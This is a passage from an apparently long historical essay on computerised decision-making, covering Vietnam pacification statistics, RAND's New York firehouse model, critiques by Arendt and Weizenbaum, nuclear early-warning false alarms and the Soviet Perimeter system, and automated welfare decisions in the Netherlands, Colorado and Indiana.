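The analysts had a serious defence, some of it from people who knew the faults of the figures well. Thomas Thayer, who had worked on the data in Saigon and at the Pentagon, pointed out that the war consisted of thousands of small events every month, scattered over 44 provinces and some 11,000 hamlets. A commander who relied on his impressions would miss slow changes. Thayer wanted consistent patterns and did not expect precise numbers from a live war. He complained that the military had put huge effort into collecting data and very little into analysing it. Enthoven also thought that Washington had analysed the war too little.

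His office could point to an example from 1967, when General Westmoreland's intelligence chief claimed that captured documents confirmed the official count of enemy dead to within 1.8 percent. Enthoven's systems analysts went through the same documents and concluded that the count was at least 30 percent too high.

William Colby, who ran the pacification programme after 1968, defended the hamlet grades in similar terms. He said they were not "a precise thermometer" but gave an idea of differences over time and between places. Dell and Querubin support him to a degree, since they find that large changes in the revised score went with real changes in security. They also find that scores tended to fall over the period they studied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everybody inflated them. Mushen and Schroden (2014) are much harsher in *Are We Winning?*, a history of how the US military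 measures its progress. They call the Vietnam measures highly unreliable and say the measures left no room for qualitative judgement or local context. The two verdicts are compatible if they are applied to different uses of the figures. A planner could use them to notice that one province was doing worse than its neighbours, but a president could not use them to tell whether he was winning, and it was this second use that had created the pressure on advisers.

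Soldiers told a joke about the Pentagon's computers. In one version, officials of the new Nixon administration feed a computer everything they can count about the United States and North Vietnam in 1969, from population to tanks, and ask when they will win. It answers, "You won in 1964!" In another, the computer runs over a weekend in 1967 and answers 1965. Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* traces the story and treats it as a joke, though people sometimes repeat it as fact. The closest thing on record is an October 1967 *Wall Street Journal* item, which reported that officials wanted a single "victory index" and that intelligence chiefs had failed to work one out.

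### The New York fire companies

RAND was meanwhile trying the same approach in New York. It began working with the city's fire department in 1968, and the following year it and Mayor John Lindsay's administration founded the New York City-RAND Institute. Alarms had risen steeply through the 1960s, crews in the poorest districts were exhausted, and new fire companies were expensive.

The analysts could not easily measure how many lives a fire company saved, so they mostly measured how fast it arrived. Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum published the best-known result in 1973. Under their square-root law, the average distance from a fire to the nearest available company is proportional to the square root of the area per available company.

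One can derive a simple version in two steps. If *n* available companies stand at random points in an area *A*, the chance that none of them is within a distance *r* of a fire is exp(−π*r*²*n*/*A*). Adding up this chance over every possible distance gives the average distance to the nearest one:

*D* = 0.5 × √(*A*/*n*)

The 0.5 applies to travel in a straight line. On a grid of streets it becomes about 0.63, but the rest of the formula stays the same. To halve the distance, a city needs four times as many companies.

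Under the law, closing a fire company seems to do the least harm where companies are close together. In a crowded district of 4 square miles with 16 companies, the average distance is a quarter of a mile, and closing one company adds only 43 feet. In an outlying district of the same size with 2 companies, closing one adds more than 1,500 feet. A planner who wants to keep the average distance down will therefore close companies in the crowded district, which in New York was often a poor one with many fires.

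But *n* is only the number of companies free to respond. On a bad night, 10 of the 16 may be out at other fires. With 6 left, the average distance is 0.41 miles, and losing one more adds about 206 feet, nearly five times the earlier figure. Even this is too low, because the remaining companies also have to fight the closed company's fires, so fewer of them will be free. The law is sound on this point, but its usefulness depends on how honestly the planner estimates *n* for busy nights.

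The city closed or moved a number of fire companies from 1972 onwards, and made deeper cuts when it nearly went bankrupt in 1975. Over the same years, fires destroyed large parts of the South Bronx and other poor neighbourhoods. In *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), Deborah and Rodrick Wallace blamed the closures. They argued that slower responses and fewer fire companies let fires spread and led landlords to abandon their buildings, and that displaced residents brought overcrowding and disease to the next neighbourhood. In *The Fires* (2010), whose subtitle refers to a "computer formula", Joe Flood says that more than two thousand people died in the city's fires over the decade and hundreds of thousands lost their homes. He also criticises the data, which came partly from firefighters timing their own journeys with stopwatches and led the analysts to conclude that traffic had little effect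 on fire engines' speed.

A more basic objection is that the average treats a journey to a tenement fire and a journey to a fire in a detached house alike. A fire that spreads to the next tenement can leave fifty families homeless, which a fire in a detached house usually cannot do, so the average leaves out much of what a fire department is for. Paxson's bomber study had gone wrong in the same way, by leaving out something that was hard to price.

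The modellers' defenders reply that the budget forced the cuts, and that RAND's formulas affected only where they were made. They add that alarms had risen sharply before any company closed, that landlords were already abandoning buildings or having them burned for the insurance, and that officials often overrode the models for political reasons. Flood's own reporting supports this last point. He describes John O'Hagan, who led the department, sending back results he disliked, and officials sparing firehouses whose neighbours had influence.

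The effect of the closures is difficult to separate from everything else that was happening in the Bronx, and the claim that a formula burned the borough down goes beyond the evidence. The political defence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because if officials overruled the model for neighbourhoods with influential friends and followed it everywhere else, the formula really applied only to people without such friends. The commissioner could tell those people that their firehouse had been chosen on the basis of the analysis, while the analysts could say that the commissioner had made the decision.

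### Judging and calculating

The classic attacks on this way of governing also date from the early 1970s. In 1971 newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war that McNamara had commissioned. The philosopher Hannah Arendt responded the same year with the essay *Lying in Politics*, in which she wrote that the Pentagon's "problem-solvers" "did not judge; they calculated". In her view, they were clever men who loved theory and were confident that they could reduce any situation to a calculation, so they lost interest in facts that did not fit. She did not think they had lacked good information, because the Papers showed that the intelligence agencies had often been right about Vietnam and that policymakers had ignored them.

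That last point weakens the case for blaming the computers, because a government that ignores accurate reports in plain prose would probably ignore accurate statistics too. Arendt's description also fits some of the analysts badly, since Enthoven's staff spent part of the war showing that the Army's figures were wrong.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers, even if computers can do them.

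His argument depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding, as he uses the word, is working out an answer from rules, which a computer can do. Choosing takes judgement, and a person who chooses is responsible for the choice in a way that no calculation can be. In the New York fire studies, for example, a mayor could use the square-root law to calculate how far the engines would have to travel if he closed a company, but he would need judgement to choose whether the Bronx or Staten Island should have the longer wait. If he said that the computer had decided, he would be failing to admit that he had made that choice himself.

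Weizenbaum's other main complaint was that people no longer knew what rules the largest programs followed, because teams of programmers had patched them for years and the original authors had left. An organisation that relied on such a program could not explain its decisions or safely change them. He claimed that in Vietnam, officers who had no idea what went on inside their computers had in effect let the machines choose which hamlets to bomb.

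Four decades later, Dell and Querubin's evidence supports that claim more than many readers in 1976 would have expected, although the grade was only one factor in the planning. It also suggests that the claim needs correcting, because the hamlet program could be understood. Dell and Querubin found its probability tables in an uncatalogued collection of papers and could reproduce every rounded score. The planners did not understand the grade because nobody had shown them how it worked, and a government can fix that without giving up computers.

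Weizenbaum's most striking example was the secret bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970, which Air Force records placed in South Vietnam. He wrote that the Pentagon's computers had turned true reports from the field into false ones, and that senior officials believed the false ones because they came from a computer. But Hal Knight, an Air Force major, told the Senate in 1973 that he had been ordered to burn the real records of the missions and send in false ones, and had done so. This falsification didn't require a computer, so the example is better evidence of the trust people placed in computer reports than of a loss of control over the machines.

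John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed the book under the title *An Unreasonable Book*. He complained that its moralising was "both vehement and vague", and warned that such moralising invites abuse by whoever holds authority. He thought it would be moral to use a program that could cure psychiatric patients. He also played down the political danger, writing that tyranny comes from control of the police and a tyrannical ideology, and that a data bank would be a minor convenience to a tyrant.

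Weizenbaum had quoted a question of McCarthy's as an example of the attitude he feared: what does a judge know that we cannot tell a computer? McCarthy stood by the question, but added that we might be able to tell the computer only eventually, and that this was more likely for knowledge that one person could reliably teach another. His answer is reasonable as a point about knowledge, since one may doubt that a judge can tell a repentant burglar from a good actor if he cannot explain how. But Weizenbaum's objection was mainly about responsibility, and it would still stand if the computer knew everything the judge did. A convicted man can appeal against a judge's decision, and the public can criticise the judge by name.

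Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory reprinted McCarthy's review together with two others, by the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Both men had worked on DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists work out the structure of molecules. DENDRAL suggests that a complicated program need not be obscure, because its rules came from chemical theory and a chemist could check its answers against a real substance. The hamlet grades, by contrast, had no theory of pacification from which to derive the probabilities, and as Pool and colleagues had conceded in 1968, there was no independent measure of pacification that could prove a grade right or wrong.

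## Computers in nuclear warning and launch, 1957 to 1991

The planners who used the hamlet grades chose targets week by week and had time to ask what a grade meant, but a president facing a nuclear attack would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

In the early 1950s the threat to North America came from Soviet bombers, which would take hours to arrive. The US Air Force built a computer network called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) to intercept them, and the first centre opened in 1958. Telephone lines carried radar readings to a computer, which combined them into one picture of the sky. An operator pointed a light gun at a suspicious blip on his screen, and the computer worked out a course for a fighter to meet it. The system was called semi-automatic because people still decided which aircraft were hostile and what to send against them.

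In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, which SAGE could not stop. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) puts the flight time from the Soviet Union to the United States at about 30 minutes. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain could detect the missiles halfway through their flight, which left 15 minutes of warning. In the early 1970s, satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines raised the warning time to 25 or 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), but missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

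### Launch on warning and its critics

The Soviet Union knew where American ICBM silos were, and as its missiles became more accurate, a surprise attack might destroy many of the ICBMs on the ground. Launch on warning meant firing them before the attack arrived. A 1975 RAND study, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. If the warning came only from radar, that left eight minutes for officers to check the alarm and wake the president, and for him to decide whether to launch. Nobody could collect and analyse the sensor readings by hand in that time.

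The main argument for launch on warning was that the possibility of it might deter a Soviet attack. Harold Brown, later President Carter's Secretary of Defense, thought in 1970 that this possibility would make an attack on the Minuteman fields risky and unattractive, since the Soviet warheads might land on empty silos. By the end of the 1970s, the American war plan included a version of launch on warning. President Reagan said in a directive that the United States did not rely on it irrevocably, but that Soviet planners should remain very uncertain about how the United States would respond.

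Many insiders disliked launch on warning. Around 1960 a study for the National Security Council said that missiles, unlike bombers, could not be recalled, and expressed doubt that warning systems could be reliable enough to justify firing them. Robert McNamara evidently thought launch on warning was feasible but unwise. He told Congress in 1961 that 15 minutes would be enough to confer and give the order, but according to a witness, he also told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that some survived. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, said it would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a severe crisis. In 1979 Colonel William Odom, a White House military adviser, wanted the option removed from the war plan because he thought that the warning systems were not good enough and that the missiles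 would mostly hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

The physicist Richard Garwin went furthest towards automation. In his plan, the national leadership would judge only whether a massive attack was under way, and the response would follow a decision made in advance. About 50 missiles would launch unarmed, and a coded signal would arm them in flight. Garwin calculated that stray electrical noise would almost never imitate the code. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it misleading, because so much else could go wrong. Soviet officers who saw 50 missiles coming could not know that they were unarmed. Garwin also proposed acting on satellite data alone, without waiting for radar confirmation.

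Besides being faster, automated retaliation could make deterrence more credible. Deterrence fails if an enemy believes that the victim's leaders would be dead, cut off or unwilling to retaliate. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, imagined an extreme solution, a doomsday machine that could kill everyone on earth. A computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. The threat would be credible because carrying it out would not depend on a president's nerve. The machine did very well on three of the qualities Kahn wanted in a deterrent, being frightening, inexorable and persuasive. He rejected it because nobody could control it, so a single mistake would kill everyone.

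The two motives require different things of a computer. A government that wants speed has to act on sensor readings before it can be sure they are right, while one that wants certainty can wait until nuclear weapons have exploded, as long as something survives to give the launch order.

### The false alerts of 1979 and 1980

The American warning system had four main command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) was inside a mountain in Colorado, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and ICBMs, was in Nebraska. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and a reserve post in Maryland. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data to all four posts. The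 other sensors sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results.

When something suspicious appeared, duty officers held a missile display conference by telephone. If it looked dangerous, they moved up to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, and nobody had ever called one.

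On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, 1,400 missiles by one count. According to the National Security Archive, software simulating an attack was being tested on NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD needed eight to conclude that there was no attack. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The satellites and radars had detected nothing. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. The Air Force then built a separate test centre with no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain.

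In a famous story about one of these alerts, Odom called Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to say that about 250 missiles were on their way, then that there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that other systems showed no launches. Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski, dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since the numbers resemble those on the June displays and the false alert that night began at about half past two.

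The June alert started when SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but within about two minutes of the first warning SAC's duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Twelve minutes into the alert, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine missiles. The Pentagon's screen then reported 220 ICBMs that had already landed, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memorandum to Carter. Although no missile had hit the Pentagon, the officers there escalated the alert to a threat assessment conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

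The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in a machine that put NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. To check that the lines worked, the machine continuously sent messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. Borning notes that the messages had none of the standard checks for errors. NORAD's own screen got its information by another route and never showed the false missiles, so the staff there could not see what they were sending to the other posts. This explanation is incomplete. On 28 May the reserve post had briefly shown 9,000 missiles, which replacing zeros with twos does not easily explain, and Brown told Carter that the chip had not failed again when tested.

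NORAD kept running the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred on 6 June. A program installed to catch the error missed it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Officers at every post knew within minutes that the data were wrong because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The senators also found that only people could order action in response to a warning, which contradicts UPI's (2019) claim that the Pentagon's computer network could order preparations for war on its own authority.

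According to their report, SAC's duty officer also had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. His order on 3 June was therefore a weak human check, much like the signature of a housing official who cannot override the program. After the alerts, SAC told him that under most conditions he should compare NORAD's messages with the direct sensor readings before alerting the bombers.

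Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, draws a harsher lesson on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). The senators had explained the threat assessment conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous, since NORAD had already said repeatedly that there was no attack. He thinks the officers were following checklists that had no step for doubting what the screen showed, and he warns people who now want a human to control nuclear AI that a human in the loop guarantees very little. His criticism of the delay is convincing, but the officers stayed well short of a launch and took only steps they could undo. The stronger reason for concern is that they did this in peacetime. As Borning says, officers would be slower to dismiss an alarm as a computer error during a war or a grave crisis.

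### How likely is an alarm to be real?

On 5 October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the warning system reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Radar echoes alone cannot establish that figure, because the chance that an alarm is real also depends on how often real attacks happen compared with false alarms.

Hart and Goldwater report that false alarms led to 147 display conferences about possible threats and four more serious threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980. The more serious kind averaged about 2.7 a year. Besides the November and June alerts, there was a Soviet training launch and a falling piece of rocket that a radar misidentified as a submarine missile. Odom got a telephone call about the rocket piece at four in the morning, which made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National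 Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The number of real attacks can only be guessed. If there would be one a century in ordinary times, and the system would detect it 99 times in 100, we can expect 0.0099 real alarms and 2.67 false ones a year. The chance that a given alarm is real is then 0.0099 ÷ (0.0099 + 2.67), or about 0.4 percent. In a bad crisis, the chance of attack in a single week might be one in twenty, while the expected number of false alarms that week would be 2.67 ÷ 52, or 0.051.

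A second, independent sensor changes the odds greatly. The last two rows assume that radar would detect 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirm one false alarm in a thousand.

| | Peace, one year | Crisis, one week |
|---|---|---|
| Expected real alarms | 0.0099 | 0.0495 |
| Expected false alarms | 2.67 | 0.051 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 0.4% | 49% |
| The same, if radar also reports missiles | 79% | 99.9% |
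| The same, if radar sees nothing | 0.004% | 1% |

On these assumptions, even a confirmed alarm in peacetime would be false about one time in five, which is a high risk to take with missiles that cannot be recalled. In the crisis, a satellite alarm that would have meant almost nothing a month earlier is right about half the time. Waiting for radar is most valuable then, because if radar detects nothing, the probability of an attack falls from 49 percent to 1 percent. But waiting uses up ten minutes or more of the warning that the satellites gave, so launch on warning tempts leaders to skip the most useful check.

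A second sensor helps confirm a warning only if it can't fail for the same reason as the first. In June 1980, screens at three command posts showed false missiles, but all the messages came through one machine, so three screens were no better evidence of an attack than one.

These figures also support SAC up to a point. If starting the engines uses some fuel and disrupts a night's sleep, and may save the bombers, a 0.4 percent chance could justify it. But Soviet observers might have noticed the engines. When reporters asked in 1980 whether one side's alert could set off the other's, a Pentagon official replied that he was going to "duck that question". Ignoring alarms was also risky. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to disregard a real one. He had reason to worry, because the GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

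### The KGB's computer model

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model to look for signs of an attack months in advance. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "surprise nuclear missile attack". It was supposed to measure objectively what Soviet theorists called the correlation of forces, and to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. The main account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the American President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

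The model combined more than 40,000 weighted elements covering military, economic and political strength. It scored the Soviet Union against the United States, which was fixed at 100. A score of 60 was considered safe and 70 desirable, while a score below 40 meant the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior. In 1984 the score was about 45.

The score may have been calculated correctly, but it only compared the two countries' strength. Reading a low score as a sign of danger required assuming that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. Better data could not test that assumption. A stagnant Soviet economy and a large American arms programme would lower the score whatever Reagan intended.

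KGB officers abroad also collected signs of war preparations. In a secret 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB chairman Yuri Andropov said the agency's main objective was not to miss such preparations. Oleg Gordievsky, the second in command of the KGB's London station and secretly a British agent, later said that officers there did not believe the alarming reports they sent, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. American advisers in Vietnam had a similar reason to send favorable reports.

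Fear was high by the autumn of 1983. In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. In 1984 American intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not expect war and that their statements were propaganda. The board believed instead that the leaders had genuinely feared a first strike, and it criticised the agencies for not asking what would happen if their judgment was wrong.

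VRYAN's contribution to the fear is uncertain. The details of its scoring come from American intelligence, not KGB files, and little evidence shows what Soviet leaders did when they saw a score. They had other reasons to be afraid, including Reagan's rhetoric and new American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. The board's evidence supports the idea that the scores made an existing fear look like an objective finding, but it doesn't show that the computer created the fear.

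### Stanislav Petrov

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites, south of Moscow. The computer reported that the United States had launched a Minuteman missile, and then four more. Petrov judged the alarm false. He reasoned that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and imperfect, and ground radars detected nothing. Investigators later attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

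In the usual account, Petrov telephoned his superiors and reported a malfunction. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that he said he refused to pass the alert to Moscow at all. He later admitted that he had not been sure. His commanders first praised him, then reprimanded him for leaving gaps in the duty log.

No one knows whether Petrov saved the world, as people often say he did. He could not fire missiles, and the officers above him could also see that the system had reported only five missiles. They would probably have waited for the radars to confirm an attack. Most of the story comes from Petrov himself and from a general who made it public in the 1990s. As late as 1987, Borning could not find out whether the Soviet system had ever raised a false alarm. Still, if an officer had passed on the warning as genuine, frightened leaders would have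 had only a few minutes to find the mistake. Petrov used a fact that the program did not take into account, that a real first strike would be enormous. This was a "broken leg" of the kind Meehl described, a fact that was easy to verify and clearly relevant.

### Perimeter

Soviet planners also worried that an American strike could kill the leaders and cut their communications before they gave any order. Their response was Perimeter, a system often called the "Dead Hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. The public account of the system relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on it, and on the American journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him for *The Dead Hand* (2009).

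In that account, the system normally lay idle and went through several steps in a war:

- Senior commanders switched it on in a crisis, which gave permission in advance.
- Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using signs such as tremors, flashes and radiation.
- The system checked whether the General Staff could still communicate.
- If there had been explosions and the General Staff was silent, authority passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker.
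- The crew launched command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving ICBMs as they flew over the country.

Perimeter resembled Kahn's machine in its purpose, but people had to act at the beginning and near the end. Soviet designers considered a version without the crew, but Hoffman reports that the authorities rejected it. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, also told an American interviewer after the Cold War that the General Staff had turned down a fully automatic design. Other former officials remembered a more automatic system, and the Russian government has not released the documents that could settle the question. It is also unclear how freely the crew could have decided, since they would have known only that bombs had fallen and that Moscow was silent, and they would have had instructions for what to do next. Bruce Blair,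 a former American launch officer, was uneasy about leaving launch orders to a few people "with so much automation".

Yarynich believed Perimeter made war less likely. A Soviet leader who received a warning like Petrov's, with ten minutes to decide, might fire because he feared he would never get another chance. He could instead switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that nothing would happen if the alarm was false and that there would still be retaliation if it was real.

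The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which supports this claim. A secret machine cannot deter a foreign enemy, a point made in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, but it can reassure the leaders who know about it. But Soviet officials kept almost everything secret, and Blair argues that launch on warning became central to Soviet strategy anyway. The reasoning is sound, and Perimeter may well have been safer than relying on speed alone, but nobody has shown that it ever calmed a Soviet leader in a crisis.

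### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, asking for a declaration that launch on warning was unconstitutional in peacetime. A federal district court dismissed the case in July 1984, and three appeal judges heard arguments in San Francisco on 10 July 1985. *Johnson v. Weinberger* (US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, 1985) contains the transcript.

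Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that only Congress can declare war, and that missiles fired on a computer's warning would start one before Congress could meet. She also argued that the president must use his own judgement as commander in chief, and that launch on warning would hand that judgement to a computer. When a judge asked whether Congress could fix the problem by approving the system, Brisson said that approval would answer only the first argument, because even Congress could not let the president give away his discretion.

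John Penrose, for the government, said the question was whether courts should rule on launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. He relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave certain issues to the elected branches. He argued that the Constitution gives military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the president, and that judges have no workable standard for ruling on a launch system. He also argued that presidents may order limited military action without a declaration of war. When a judge asked whether a nuclear launch would be limited, Penrose said he thought it would be limited in time, and the court replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone." Penrose also argued that Congress had approved the system by paying for it.

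One of the judges stated Johnson's theory more clearly than his lawyer had, saying that if no human takes part in the final decision, then the decision to install the system is the decision to go to war, and the president has made it without Congress. Another asked whether the president would have needed Congress's permission to shoot down bombers approaching Pearl Harbor, and suggested that the ability to respond quickly might deter an attack. The judges also pressed Brisson on whether the system existed. She first said it did, then agreed that the complaint described something still in development, and finally said the complaint might need amending.

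That uncertainty hurt the case, and secrecy made it hard to avoid. Johnson relied on public statements, while the officials who knew the procedures would neither confirm nor deny them. The policy was meant to keep the Soviet Union uncertain, but it also left American judges uncertain.

Johnson's theory also assumed more automation than anyone had proved. In the procedures that Hart and Goldwater described, the president still had to give the order. Johnson's better point was that a president with a few minutes to decide and a screen showing many missiles may have little practical ability to do anything except agree. The appeal failed. Johnson sued again, this time alleging that launch on warning was already in operation, and in 1988 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of that case too, treating it as a political question.

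## Software in benefits offices and criminal courts, 1985 to 2018

By 1986, a computer was deciding Dutch student grants on its own. Clifford Johnson never proved that a computer could also start a nuclear war without a human decision.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the student grants office came to automate its decisions. At first, the decisions were made by what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called street-level bureaucrats, officials who deal directly with the public and have considerable discretion. They guessed the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials also telephoned students to ask how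 they were getting on.

The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Before a computer could print standard letters, someone had to define the standard cases. Those definitions showed the office which facts to ask for, so it could standardise the forms too. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and an official pressed a button to accept it. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in such detail that staff only had to type in the forms, and an official looked at an application only if the student objected. By the late 1990s the typists were disappearing too, because students entered their own data and other agencies supplied the rest.

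Traffic fines changed much faster. Speeding was a criminal matter in the Netherlands until 1990, so a police officer could let an apologetic driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. After 1990 a camera photographed the number plate, and a central agency's computer sent out a fixed fine. The driver could still appeal to the prosecutor, but a missing sign no longer lowered the fine.

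Bovens and Zouridis saw many advantages in this automation. A computer's decision is not swayed, for example, by the sight of an applicant arriving by car. They cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when software supported officials fully. Most errors occurred when the software covered only part of a case, because officials relied on it too heavily.

Their main point is that discretion had moved to the people who designed the systems, who had to decide what each vague term in the law meant before a computer could apply it. The designers of the grants system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. The program applied that interpretation to everyone, whereas an official who misread the rules would have got only his own files wrong.

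The Dutch history gives only weak support to the idea that officials automate to escape blame. Politicians approved new computers and amended the rules gradually, without openly debating whether they wanted the result. The fines agency's initial choice to leave its telephone number off penalty notices does look like avoidance. The agency did not think the public should be able to reach it, though the omission also saved the cost of answering calls. Bovens and Zouridis proposed adding clauses that let officials depart from the rules in hard cases, publishing decision trees, and having parliament review how agencies turn laws into software.

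### Colorado's wrong rules

Colorado had no such review when, in September 2004, it launched a single system to decide claims for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the rules into tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them. Citron (2008) found in *Technological Due Process* that the programmers had entered more than 900 incorrect rules by April 2007. The system denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility", and gave food stamps to college students who did not work enough hours to qualify.

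One of the wrong rules concerned women with breast or cervical cancer. The law let them have Medicaid without a test of income or assets, but the program applied one. Ruth Keller, an invented patient, earns 1,900 dollars a month and has 3,500 dollars in savings. With invented limits, and leaving out the minor conditions, her claim runs like this:

| Condition | In the law? | In the program? | Mrs Keller |
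|---|---|---|---|
| Needs treatment for breast or cervical cancer | Yes | Yes | Meets it |
| Has no other health insurance | Yes | Yes | Meets it |
| Earns less than 1,200 dollars a month | No | Yes | Fails |
| Has less than 2,000 dollars in savings | No | Yes | Fails |

She is entitled to treatment, but the program's rules exclude her. Her file is accurate, so a caseworker who checks it will find nothing wrong. A caseworker who knows the law could get her covered by entering a false income, and Citron reports that workers did use fictitious data to get around the system's errors. Officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. But the same system handled food stamps, so a false income might have distorted her food stamp calculation. The *Denver Post* reported on the cancer rule in May 2005, and the programmers corrected it in March 2007.

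Colorado's legislature had not voted for an income test for cancer patients. Most kinds of Medicaid have one, so a programmer may have copied the usual rule. Citron says programmers often lack knowledge of the policy and prefer yes-or-no questions. Federal law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer in a hurry might code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions, much as the specification writer left out the one Mrs Dale needed. Colorado also tested the system for only twenty days in a few counties before using it everywhere. The error rate in food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent.

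Caseworkers reviewed the computer's results before issuing them, which Citron takes as evidence that automation bias makes human review nearly worthless. But the workarounds suggest that at least some of the errors got through because many workers could see that the computer was wrong but had no honest way to overrule it. Citron could count the wrong rules because the programmers listed their corrections in release notes. If caseworkers had each misread the law in their own way, there would have been no such list, and no single correction could have fixed all their mistakes.

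Translating law into software remains difficult. Researchers at a 2024 workshop still listed it among the problems that needed work (Albiston, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*).

### Indiana's contract with IBM

Indiana handed over the caseworker's job as well as the rules. Governor Mitch Daniels called the state's welfare system the worst in America, and it did have problems with errors, fraud and poor service. According to the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016), the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM in December 2006. People would apply online or through a call centre, without meeting a caseworker, and staff would process claims centrally. In March 2007, about 70 percent of the welfare agency's employees went to work for ACS, a company in IBM's group.

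The new arrangement began in twelve counties in October 2007 and immediately had problems, with late decisions and callers who could not get through. The state extended it anyway, eventually to 59 of the 92 counties. Floods and a recession brought in far more claims than anyone had planned for, and the state added to IBM's tasks eleven times. In December 2008, Daniels still said the new system was "far better than what preceded it".

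Applicants had to send up to 20 or 30 documents, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that represented some of them. If one was missing, the agency rejected the claim for "failure to cooperate" without saying which one. The agency gave the same reason when it cut off Omega Young, who had missed an appointment to renew her benefits because she was in hospital with cancer. She could then no longer afford her medicine or rent. Virginia Eubanks, who wrote a book about such systems, told NPR (2018) that Young died on 1 March 2009 and won her appeal the next day.

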